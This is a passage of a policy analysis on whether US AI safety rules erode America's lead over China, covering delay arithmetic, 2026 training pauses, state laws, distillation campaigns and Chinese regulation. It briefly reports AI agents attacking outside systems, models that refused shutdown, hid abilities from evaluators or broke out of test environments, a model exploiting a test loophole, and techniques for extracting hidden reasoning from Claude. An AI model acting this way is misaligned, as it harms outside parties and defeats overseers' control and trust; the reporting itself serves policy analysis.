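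If the rule lowers the rate of progress instead, the delay grows without limit. Developers who progress 10 per cent more slowly achieve in twelve months what would otherwise have taken them 10.8. They are 1.2 months behind after one year, 2.4 after two, and a little over seven after six, which is roughly the whole present lead. In terms of compute, this is like growing about 4.3-fold a year instead of fivefold, a difference few people would notice in any single year.

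Opponents of regulation have their strongest argument here. They only need to show that regulation as a whole discourages some investment or research each year while Chinese developers continue at their old speed, not that any particular audit is expensive. No study has established that American AI rules slow progress by anything like 10 per cent, and that figure is only an illustration. But even a slowdown of 2 or 3 per cent would add up over time, and it would be almost impossible to detect in a field that progresses so unevenly.

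Abiri lists three ways companies claim oversight slows them down: compliance takes money from research, reviews delay products, and researchers and investors move to countries with fewer rules. Compliance costs and reviews usually cause a fixed delay. Losing people and capital could lower the rate of progress, so evidence on investment matters more to the China argument than evidence on paperwork.

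A fixed delay can also grow if lawmakers keep adding rules. If they add one rule a year and each takes up 1 per cent of compute, the delay grows by a little over two days a year, which is negligible next to a lead of several months. If each takes up 10 per cent, it grows by 24 days a year. New York's financial regulator will have the power to consider further reporting duties without a new statute, so a lawmaker worried about growing delays could reasonably ask for limits on that power or an expiry date.

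### What the stoppages of 2026 cost

American companies interrupted their work several times in 2026, though no safety statute required them to. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around the models' safeguards against cyber attacks. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The department had reversed its decision by 1 July, when Graylin and Rosenwasser published their account, so the suspension lasted less than three weeks.

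The order interrupted sales but did not forbid training. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose such controls, argue that it still affected research, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading laboratories were born abroad. That overstates the effect, since many people born abroad are now American citizens. Graylin and Rosenwasser regard the loss of foreign customers' trust as the main harm, and point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as available across borders. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, so the order can only have affected how and when it presented the model. A loss of trust may be real, but nobody can yet estimate its effect on the lead in months.

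The training pauses followed incidents in which the companies' own AI agents had attacked outside systems. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, according to Axios. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. The company released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after publishing that post, and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

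Both companies paused only part of their training, so the length of each pause is a rough upper limit on the delay it caused. OpenAI lost at most a few weeks in August, and probably less because its other work continued.

OpenAI's second pause, in September, was much wider. The company stopped all other tool-use training and evaluation of its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed. The delay from a pause without an end date is the hardest to estimate in advance. But GPT-6.1 Astra already existed, so shelving it kept a capability from customers but not from OpenAI.

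Alexander argues that small rules now may prevent a much harsher reaction after a catastrophe. A testing rule that causes five days of delay would save time overall if it lowered the chance of a 30-day stoppage by 17 percentage points. The events of 2026 offer only limited support for his argument, because California's law was already in force and did not prevent the incidents. They do show that a company may have to stop even when no law requires it to.

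### Conflicting state laws

*Adam Thierer Testimony* (2025) makes a broader case against state regulation. Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in under five months. He asked members to imagine someone in a dorm room or garage who wants to build a new AI product and faces "hundreds of different regulatory definitions", along with compliance requirements and threats of liability. He argued that such rules would ruin small companies first and weaken the country against China. He proposed a temporary ban on state AI rules and cited a 1998 law that stopped states from imposing discriminatory taxes on the internet.

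Several Democratic governors shared part of his concern. Ned Lamont of Connecticut complained of a "patchwork quilt of regulations", and Jared Polis of Colorado criticised the complexity of an AI law he had signed. Polis signed a lighter replacement in May 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

The number of state AI bills exaggerates the problem, since most never become law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 in 2025, of which states enacted 131, or about 12 per cent. The CCIA also estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, though Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI across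 the economy, so even by the industry's estimate, the main cost of differing state laws is slower adoption, not slower frontier research.

Some state laws do conflict. According to Keith, CCIA president Matt Schruers told a panel in December 2026 that some laws require online services to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal data needed to do it. A company cannot comply with both by following the stricter law.

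The frontier laws differ in that a developer that reports an incident within 72 hours meets New York's and Illinois's deadlines and also California's 15-day deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a national standard in practice. The laws don't apply to Thierer's garage entrepreneur unless he trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Thierer's argument is stronger against rules that affect adoption, which apply to the many companies that build on AI or use it.

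Thierer testified before New York and Illinois passed their laws, and future states could still depart from the common model. If a state adopted the release ban that New York removed, every developer selling nationwide would have to account for it.

### What research on regulation has found

Economists have studied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in 2018, more closely than any AI law. Some of the results support Thierer. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared young technology companies in the EU with American ones and found that the European companies raised less money, in fewer deals, after the law took effect. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's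 store. It attributed the loss of about a third of the available apps to the law and found that the number of new apps fell by half.

These are large effects, and the fall in investment could slow growth year after year. But the GDPR applies to almost any company that handles Europeans' personal data, including a two-person app business, while the state frontier laws place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The loss of many small developers under the GDPR is therefore weak evidence of what a risk report costs OpenAI.

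The legal scholar Anu Bradford accepts that digital regulation imposes real costs, especially on smaller firms, but doubts that it explains why Europe trails the United States in technology. According to Abiri's summary of her work, Bradford gives more weight to shallow and fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. Her explanation is compatible with the GDPR studies, because a law can reduce investment that was already low mainly for other reasons.

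Abiri goes further and argues that good rules often speed companies up. He reports that IBM took 58 per cent less time to clear third-party data for use after adopting common standards on where data comes from. He also cites the British financial regulator's "sandbox", in which firms test new products under supervision. It shortened the time to authorisation by 40 per cent, and firms that completed testing successfully attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers.

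Both examples are weak evidence against the China argument. IBM was measuring its own programme. The sandbox was faster than the regulator's ordinary procedure, but not necessarily faster than having no procedure. Firms that passed the tests were probably already stronger than their peers, so investors might have preferred them anyway.

The most developed version of Abiri's view comes from environmental economics. Porter and van der Linde argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995) that well-designed environmental rules push firms to find improvements they had overlooked, and that the gains can partly or even fully cover the cost of compliance. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed the evidence in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017) and concluded that such rules generally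 have small effects on competitiveness and encourage cleaner technology, but that the benefits of this innovation do not appear to outweigh the costs for the regulated firms.

Environmental rules led to more of the innovation regulators wanted, so AI safety rules would probably lead to better tools for testing and monitoring models. Those tools might also help companies make models more capable, since a company that understands its models' failures can fix them sooner. But the environmental evidence gives no reason to expect safety rules to speed up frontier AI progress overall.

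The newsletter Navigating AI Risks offered a closer parallel in 2023. In 1974 Congress limited how much credit card holders could lose to fraud, so the payment networks could no longer pass those losses on to them. The networks responded by building a system to detect suspicious purchases, one of the first commercial uses of neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models. The newsletter used such cases to argue that regulation can promote innovation, and asserted that audits and reporting duties would have "a minimal impact" on the pace of research. However, the credit card rule made companies pay for the harm, whereas the state frontier laws mostly make them describe and report it. Disclosure laws therefore burden companies less, but also give them less incentive to invent something.

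## How far Chinese progress depends on American progress

A rule that delays American developers by three months shortens their lead by three months only if Chinese developers keep up their old pace. They may not, because some of their progress comes from *fast following*, which means staying close behind a leader by copying or reusing its work. In the autumn 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, the unaided lead equals the observed lead plus X, where X is the number of months Chinese developers gain from American work. If X is close to zero, an American slowdown will hardly affect Chinese progress. If X is large, a slowdown will leave Chinese developers with less to learn from.

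### Distillation and the campaigns of 2026

To distil a stronger model, a developer collects large numbers of its answers and trains its own model on them. The answers are most useful when they include the model's *reasoning*, the working it writes out before its final answer. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, the result depends partly on how many answers the copier can get and partly on how much compute it has for training. Developers routinely distil their own models, and the dispute is over companies that copy a rival's model against its terms of use.

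Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese companies reach it through resellers who open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and replace any that Anthropic bans. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a question and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

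In June, Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told senators about nearly 29 million more exchanges with Claude, this time by Alibaba. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covered seven Chinese companies and gave exchange counts for five.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
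|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The total is about 190 million, twelve times the February figure, although the two figures cover different periods. Some of the methods were new. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept some of the exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company. The reseller sells access to American models but no Chinese ones.

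Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter export controls, so its figures need support from other sources, and there is some. CyberScoop reports that in September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency jointly described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* found Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 that explain how to distil the reasoning of leading models, and some that discuss how to avoid detection.

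*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute. He calls distillation a standard compression technique and accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". This is a defence of distillation in general and doesn't address the fake accounts.

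The copying was clearly large-scale, but the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much it helped. Z.ai, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up transcripts it already had. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, accepts that distillation can help a company catch up much faster, but calls the impact of the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February "very mixed".

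### How many months distillation is worth

The best-known estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), whose sixteenfold compute ratio implies a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation would cut this lead by about half, leaving China about 6.5 months behind, which is close to the observed gap of seven months.

IFP calibrated this on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments with R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. DeepSeek trained several smaller existing models on R1's answers, a method called distillation. Epoch AI reports that R1 scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while distilled models with 32 billion, 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 62.1, 49.1 and 33.8 per cent. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 7-billion model scored 92.8 per cent against R1's 97.3. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis,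 estimates that distillation cut the initial training compute needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH.

IFP's estimate is easier to compare with Ho's when converted back into compute. Under the formula from the section on measuring the lead, recovering half the months is equivalent to multiplying compute by the square root of the ratio, and the square root of 16 is 4. IFP's estimate therefore implies that distillation has the same effect as quadrupling compute. Ho's guess, based on a wider range of benchmarks, is a "several-fold" gain that falls short of tenfold. The two estimates agree, but they are hardly independent because both rely on the R1 experiments.

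The result is sensitive to the size of this gain. The table uses thirteenfold yearly growth in effective compute and a starting lead of 13 months.

| Distillation is worth | Months recovered | Months of lead left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the compute | 3 | 10 |
| 4 times | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 6 times | 8 | 5 |
| 10 times | 11 | 2 |

The R1 experiments may exaggerate the gain from distillation. DeepSeek had all of R1's reasoning, whereas an outsider copying Claude usually sees only a summary. Distillation also works best on narrow skills such as mathematics, and distilled models often do worse on tasks that require broad knowledge. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* adds that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of training. But Chinese companies may have far more data than the experiments used. Ho notes that about 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) are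 enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

The near-match with the observed lead also leaves no room for any other form of copying, so ChinaTalk's author thinks that X is somewhat larger than 6.5 months. But seven plus 6.5 plus his two extra months for models kept in-house is already 15.5 months, more than his overall estimate of 13 to 14 for the unaided lead. The figures fit together better if compute alone implies a lead longer than 13 months. The same compute ratio gives 21 months if Chinese developers are stuck with older training methods, so an unaided lead of between 13 and 21 months is reasonable. The lower half of that range is more likely, because Chinese developers would find some of the newer methods themselves.

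In Epoch AI's history of the lag, the longest gap was 14 months, in May 2024. The American agencies date the distillation campaigns from that year. If copying had barely begun by May, 14 months may be roughly how far behind China would be without it. But Chinese companies were also newer to the field then, and the compute ratio may have been different.

### Methods, data and people

A developer can also copy a method without copying a model. Researchers read papers and the reports that accompany new models, or question a model to work out how its developer built it. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. Ho's example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Reasoning models also spread quickly after OpenAI released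 its first one. Together, these cases are good evidence that methods spread within months.

Ho doubts that copying American methods closes much of the gap. A company that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would make further progress in that time. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently can't get all the knowledge they need by copying. American companies can copy Chinese methods too. The AI Futures Project describes a field in which every company constantly takes ideas from every other.

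When American and Chinese laboratories copy each other, the lead may not narrow much, but Chinese progress still depends on American research. If most new methods come from American laboratories and both countries use them, fewer American discoveries would slow both countries.

There is much less evidence about training data. Frontier companies pay high prices for new datasets and for *training environments*, simulated workplaces in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. A ChinaTalk writer says that vendors often sell the same products more widely months later at much lower prices. He gives a hypothetical example in which a later buyer pays a tenth of the original price, but he cites no sales records. The savings would matter most to Chinese start-ups, which are short of money as well as chips.

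Chinese companies may need to buy less training material now that American models can produce it for them. Anthropic reports that Z.ai used Claude to write training tasks along with their solutions, and that Xiaomi used it to rebuild software environments from saved coding sessions. Alibaba used Claude to develop training environments and to research model designs. American models therefore help Chinese companies do research, in addition to providing outputs to train on, and this help will grow as the models get better at research.

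Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them, and the AI Futures Project says that companies question new recruits about their former employers' technical secrets. But most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, according to Ho, who thinks pay is part of the reason. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, and their counterparts at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Stanford University finding that the flow of technology experts to the United States has slowed to a trickle. If this continues, American companies will lose talent, but fewer people will be able to take American methods back to China. Nobody has estimated how many months of progress China gains from researchers changing jobs.

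### Theft and American chips

Theft can transfer more than distillation does. Someone who steals a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, needs only enough chips to run it. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That case did not involve a finished frontier model. Successful thefts tend to stay hidden, so a short list of known cases doesn't prove that theft is rare. In the AI Futures Project's scenario for the next few years, China steals both secrets and weights and still stays three to six months behind. That scenario is a forecast by people who expect compute to decide the contest, not evidence of how much theft has helped so far.

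Chinese companies also depend on American chips, and the evidence for this is stronger. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in South East Asian data centres. This was possible because American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand.

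A safety rule for American developers would not cut off these chips, so China's dependence on them does little to slow it down when American laboratories slow down. The effect of the chips also depends on how China divides them up. According to Just Security, the Federal Reserve found in October 2025 that the United States had 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China had 14 per cent. This ratio of about five is much smaller than the ratio between the two countries' top companies. The AI Futures Project considers a case in which China puts 10 per cent of the world's compute into one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 per cent. In the formula with thirteenfold growth, those shares give an unaided lead of only two to three months.

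Anthropic claims that if Washington stopped both distillation and the evasion of chip controls, it might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The lower figure is close to IFP's estimate for compute alone. A 24-month lead would require a US-to-China compute ratio of about 170 at thirteenfold annual growth, or 25 if Chinese companies also lost access to new training methods. Tighter enforcement could plausibly produce a ratio of 25, but it would not stop Chinese researchers from learning new methods from papers.

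### Defences, and why coding skills still leak

American companies have made copying harder during 2026. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, software looks for patterns of mass extraction, and suspicious accounts may have to verify their identity. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests such defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. Both figures are the companies' own, and neither measures how much less capable the next Chinese models will be.

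Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that American companies can keep their models' reasoning from Chinese companies. Anthropic returns a coded reference in place of Claude's raw reasoning, and its system uses the reference to look up the reasoning later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into full text. Another Chinese company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, and the company used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. ChinaTalk also describes research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved greatly after training on these reconstructions.

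Anthropic's restrictions seem to have worked better in one case. Z.ai tried to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable, found its safeguards too strong, and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model. Anthropic has seen no attempts against Mythos 5, which the public cannot use.

Hiding a model's reasoning does little to prevent copying when the visible work is itself valuable. On a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number, the hidden reasoning contains nearly everything a copier wants. In *agentic coding*, where a model writes and tests software over many steps, the user's own computer has to run the model's commands, so the user can see each file the model edits and each test it runs. Copiers can record these steps, run the tests to find out which attempts succeeded, and train their own model on those. They can then continue with reinforcement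 learning, because the tests automatically score their model's new attempts.

According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies have copied more in agentic coding than in any other area, and China is closest to the frontier there. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges in Anthropic's February count were aimed at agentic coding, and software engineering was among Alibaba's targets. Coding matters more than most skills because AI research consists largely of writing software, so a model with copied coding skills can help build the next one.

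These defences will eventually test the estimates of X. If distillation shortens the Chinese lag by about half a year, the lag should grow during 2027 as long as the defences hold. Washington tightened its rules on rented chips at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell how much of any growth is due to the defences.

### Would Chinese laboratories keep up on their own?

Some observers think the importance of copying has been exaggerated. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that training on frontier models' answers is a very efficient way to start developing a new model's reasoning, but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress. On this view, losing access to those answers would not substantially slow Chinese companies. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* says these companies have excellent researchers, substantial compute and strong models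 of their own before any copying begins.

The argument is strongest on efficiency. Companies with few chips have good reason to find ways to use less compute, and DeepSeek has invented several. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) reduces the memory a model needs while it writes, and GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute. Companies with very large training runs may be more reluctant to try risky new methods, because a failed run costs them more. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with a tenth of the compute used for OpenAI's o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

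Ho replies that a shortage of chips also makes new methods harder to find. Most of an AI company's compute goes to experiments, and researchers often need large ones to learn whether a method still works at scale. Some discoveries help large training runs more than small ones. He points out that modern language models, scaling laws (which predict how performance improves with compute) and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. Chinese inventions also reach American companies quickly, especially when the inventors publish them.

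His historical examples are weaker evidence than they look. Google and OpenAI produced two of the three before Chinese companies were seriously competing at the frontier, so they are weak evidence of what DeepSeek might invent now. R1 is a more recent test, but it is inconclusive because DeepSeek built it after o1 had shown that the approach worked, and we can't tell how much of the saving came from that knowledge. The AI Futures Project says Western models released at about the same time as R1 probably offered better performance for their price. Ho himself doesn't rule out a Chinese breakthrough as important as reasoning models.

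The AI Futures Project also argues that more Chinese talent would make little difference. In its model of future AI research, a workforce a thousand times larger, all as good as today's best researchers, speeds up progress only 25-fold because compute is limited. It concludes that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent "barely even registers". That doesn't quite follow, because if a thousandfold increase gives a 25-fold speed-up, a simple power law implies that a fourfold increase makes research nearly twice as fast. A better reason to doubt that talent will give China an edge is that it may have no such advantage, since the United States recruits from the whole world.

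China could depend on American models and still make progress without them. IFP's estimate implies that losing them would increase China's lag from about seven months to about 13, after which China would progress at its previous speed if the compute ratio held steady. If the lag took two years to grow that much, China would progress at about three-quarters of its former speed during those years. That would be a serious setback, but Chinese companies would remain strong competitors.

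### Copying in the other direction

If a Chinese company took the lead, American companies would want to follow it as closely as Chinese companies follow them now. At present they could do so easily, because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, and American companies can examine them and train on their outputs without an account that the developer could block. Sequoia Capital notes that a Western laboratory can lawfully learn from Moonshot's Kimi, while the makers of GPT and Claude prohibit equivalent use of their models.

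Chinese companies could stop publishing. Anthropic says they already seem to be keeping their best models private, and Ho has seen signs of the same shift at Alibaba. They would have even more reason to do this if they took the lead.

American companies would then have to distil through paid access, as Chinese companies do now. They would probably be better at the training stage, because they have far more compute. But they would be more exposed to lawsuits if they used fake accounts or broke a rival's terms of use. Anthropic has asked Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, and such a law could apply to American companies too. If the Chinese leader sold its model only within China, or offered it only to selected partners as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, American companies would have little to distil.

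If a Chinese company took the lead, American companies could still learn from published research, from people they recruited and from the behaviour of its model. That would probably be enough to reproduce a new method within months, as Chinese companies did after o1. A Chinese company that led with less compute would presumably be ahead because of better methods, and once American companies learned those methods, they could apply them on a larger scale. They would be in a much worse position if China had also caught up in compute. No Chinese company has yet held a clear overall lead, so we can only infer how fast American companies would catch up.

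## China's own rules, its aims and the contest over adoption

American officials who point out that China won't pause seldom mention that China also regulates AI. Premise 3 of the permanence claim depends partly on China's rules, because any delay they cause Chinese developers offsets some of the delay that an American rule causes. China's rules mostly delay the launch of products for the public, while placing hardly any limits on training a frontier model.

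### What binds Chinese developers

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, first regulated services that use algorithms to recommend content. Since March 2022 these services have had to let users turn recommendations off, and those able to sway public opinion must file details of their algorithms. In January 2023 the CAC added rules for synthetic media such as cloned voices and face swaps, including a requirement that providers label media that could mislead people. Rules for generative AI, including chatbots, followed in August 2023.

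Providers of generative AI must obtain their training data lawfully. A service that could sway public opinion, which in practice includes any general chatbot, also needs a security assessment and a filing before launch. Under technical requirements from 2024, companies must keep at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90 per cent of a sample of answers is acceptable. The list of risks they must test for begins with content that violates "core socialist values". By the end of March 2025 the CAC had registered 346 services.

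China's generative AI rules exempt companies, universities and research institutes that don't offer their systems to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore train a model of any size, and use it for its own research, without filing anything under these rules. California's SB 53, by contrast, doesn't restrict releases but requires reports even on models that companies use only internally.

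Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months in 2023 while the CAC finished writing the rules, then released several major products once the rules took effect, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. They could keep training models while they waited, and approval now takes weeks, so the rules now do little to delay their work at the frontier.

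Regulators have since turned to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In May 2026, the CAC and two ministries issued a policy telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The government has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. According to CNA, Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, says the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

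| Chinese measure | Status | What it covers | Effect on frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation rules, 2022 | Binding | Services that recommend content | None |
| Synthetic media rules, 2023 | Binding | Services that generate or alter media | Slight, through duties on data |
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Binding | Services open to the public | Duties on data for public models; no limit on size or ability |
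| Agent policy, 2026 | Government policy, with a mandatory standard in drafting | AI agents | Safety work on agents |
| Safety framework, 2026 | Voluntary | Development and use of AI | Advice |
| National AI law | Planned | Not yet known | Not yet known |

### The framework and the missing law

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the fullest official account of what worries Beijing about AI. TC260 is a technical committee that works under the CAC's guidance, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's most influential AI standards body. The framework says that AI already shows a tendency to speed up its own progress, with models improving themselves, and that people should watch whether progress outruns human control. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment into outside systems. It calls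 for AI to remain under human control at all times, but it also names innovation as the first priority and calls for regulators to leave room for mistakes.

The framework includes voluntary safety advice for developing and using models. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, explains in 华侨网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that it is guidance, but that regulators can use it as a benchmark for companies. Chinese companies have good reason to keep regulators satisfied because they need approval for their next chatbot, so the advice probably carries more weight than an equivalent American document would.

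China still has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but none appeared. On 3 November 2026 an official of the state planning agency said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). He gave no date, and nobody has said whether the law would restrict training.

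Until then the courts fill part of the gap. In September the Supreme People's Court told judges how to apply existing law to AI disputes. People harmed by AI must generally prove fault, but makers of defective physical products such as self-driving cars face stricter liability, as Mondaq's *China's Supreme Court Issues Landmark Judicial Rules On AI* (2026) explains.

### Lenient by design

The legal scholar Angela Zhang argues that even the binding rules are milder than they look. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, she describes Chinese AI legislation as mainly a signal to companies, investors and local governments that Beijing wants the technology to grow. She says it offers the public little protection. She calls this approach strategically lenient and thinks it may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

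The history of the generative AI rules fits her account. The April 2023 draft required providers to ensure their training data was accurate and truthful. The final text asks them to take effective measures to improve its accuracy, and adds the exemption for work not offered to the public. But the regulator is strict about political content, and a model that fails on that subject doesn't launch.

Zhang's argument mostly supports those who say that China won't slow down to match other countries. But they rarely quote her warning that lenient oversight could lead to accidents, and an accident with a Chinese model could do harm well outside China.

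Her earlier book *High Wire* gives a reason to doubt that the leniency will last. She describes a cycle in which Beijing lets technology companies grow with little oversight and then cracks down abruptly. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company linked to Alibaba, and five months later they fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion. A similar campaign against AI companies could delay them more than any American audit delays OpenAI, but American lawmakers can't plan around it because nobody can predict when it would come.

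### Chinese answers to the calls to slow down

When Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for slower progress in September 2026, Chinese state media treated it as a move against China. CNA reports that China Daily compared the proposal to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Experts interviewed for the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) said that Johnson's refusal of a moratorium and Amodei's plea for pacing were both meant to preserve American dominance. "No company will actually slow down," said Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

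The suspicion has some basis. Amodei's appeal also demanded tighter chip controls and action against distillation, so his plan as written would slow China more than the United States. But Ma was wrong that no company would slow down, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their training by then.

On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of fearmongering. But the next day, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), he said the speed of AI progress made it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control".

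Prominent Chinese scientists gave more detailed answers at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. He opposed restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). The Free Press Journal reports that he would accept limits on systems that can exceed their design or rewrite their own goals.

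Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace. He cited civil aviation as an example of strict safety rules coexisting with innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated, was more worried and cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. The panellists reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement.

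These men advise the government but don't speak for it. Their remarks are still good evidence that Beijing would not join a general slowdown at an American company's request. They are much weaker evidence against ordinary safety rules. California, New York and Illinois already require the incident reporting Gong discusses, and Gao's exception for systems that rewrite their own goals is close to the concern behind Trahan's outline for the FRONTIER Act.

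Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, questioned whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that worried Americans. He said Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", as quoted in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* by the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke. The remark supports the claim that China won't stop, and suggests that Chinese caution may grow as the gap closes. Thorbecke doubts that Chinese companies need to catch up before they face such risks, because Kimi K3 has already exploited a loophole in a test environment. She concludes that China is no longer a convincing excuse for American inaction, and mentions its "burdensome regulations". Those regulations do burden chatbots, but that is little evidence of how much they burden frontier training.

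### The talks between Washington and Beijing

If both governments limited AI together, neither would have to fear falling behind the other, but their talks are far from that point. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes how Trump and Xi Jinping put AI on the agenda at their Beijing summit in May 2026. In September, they agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

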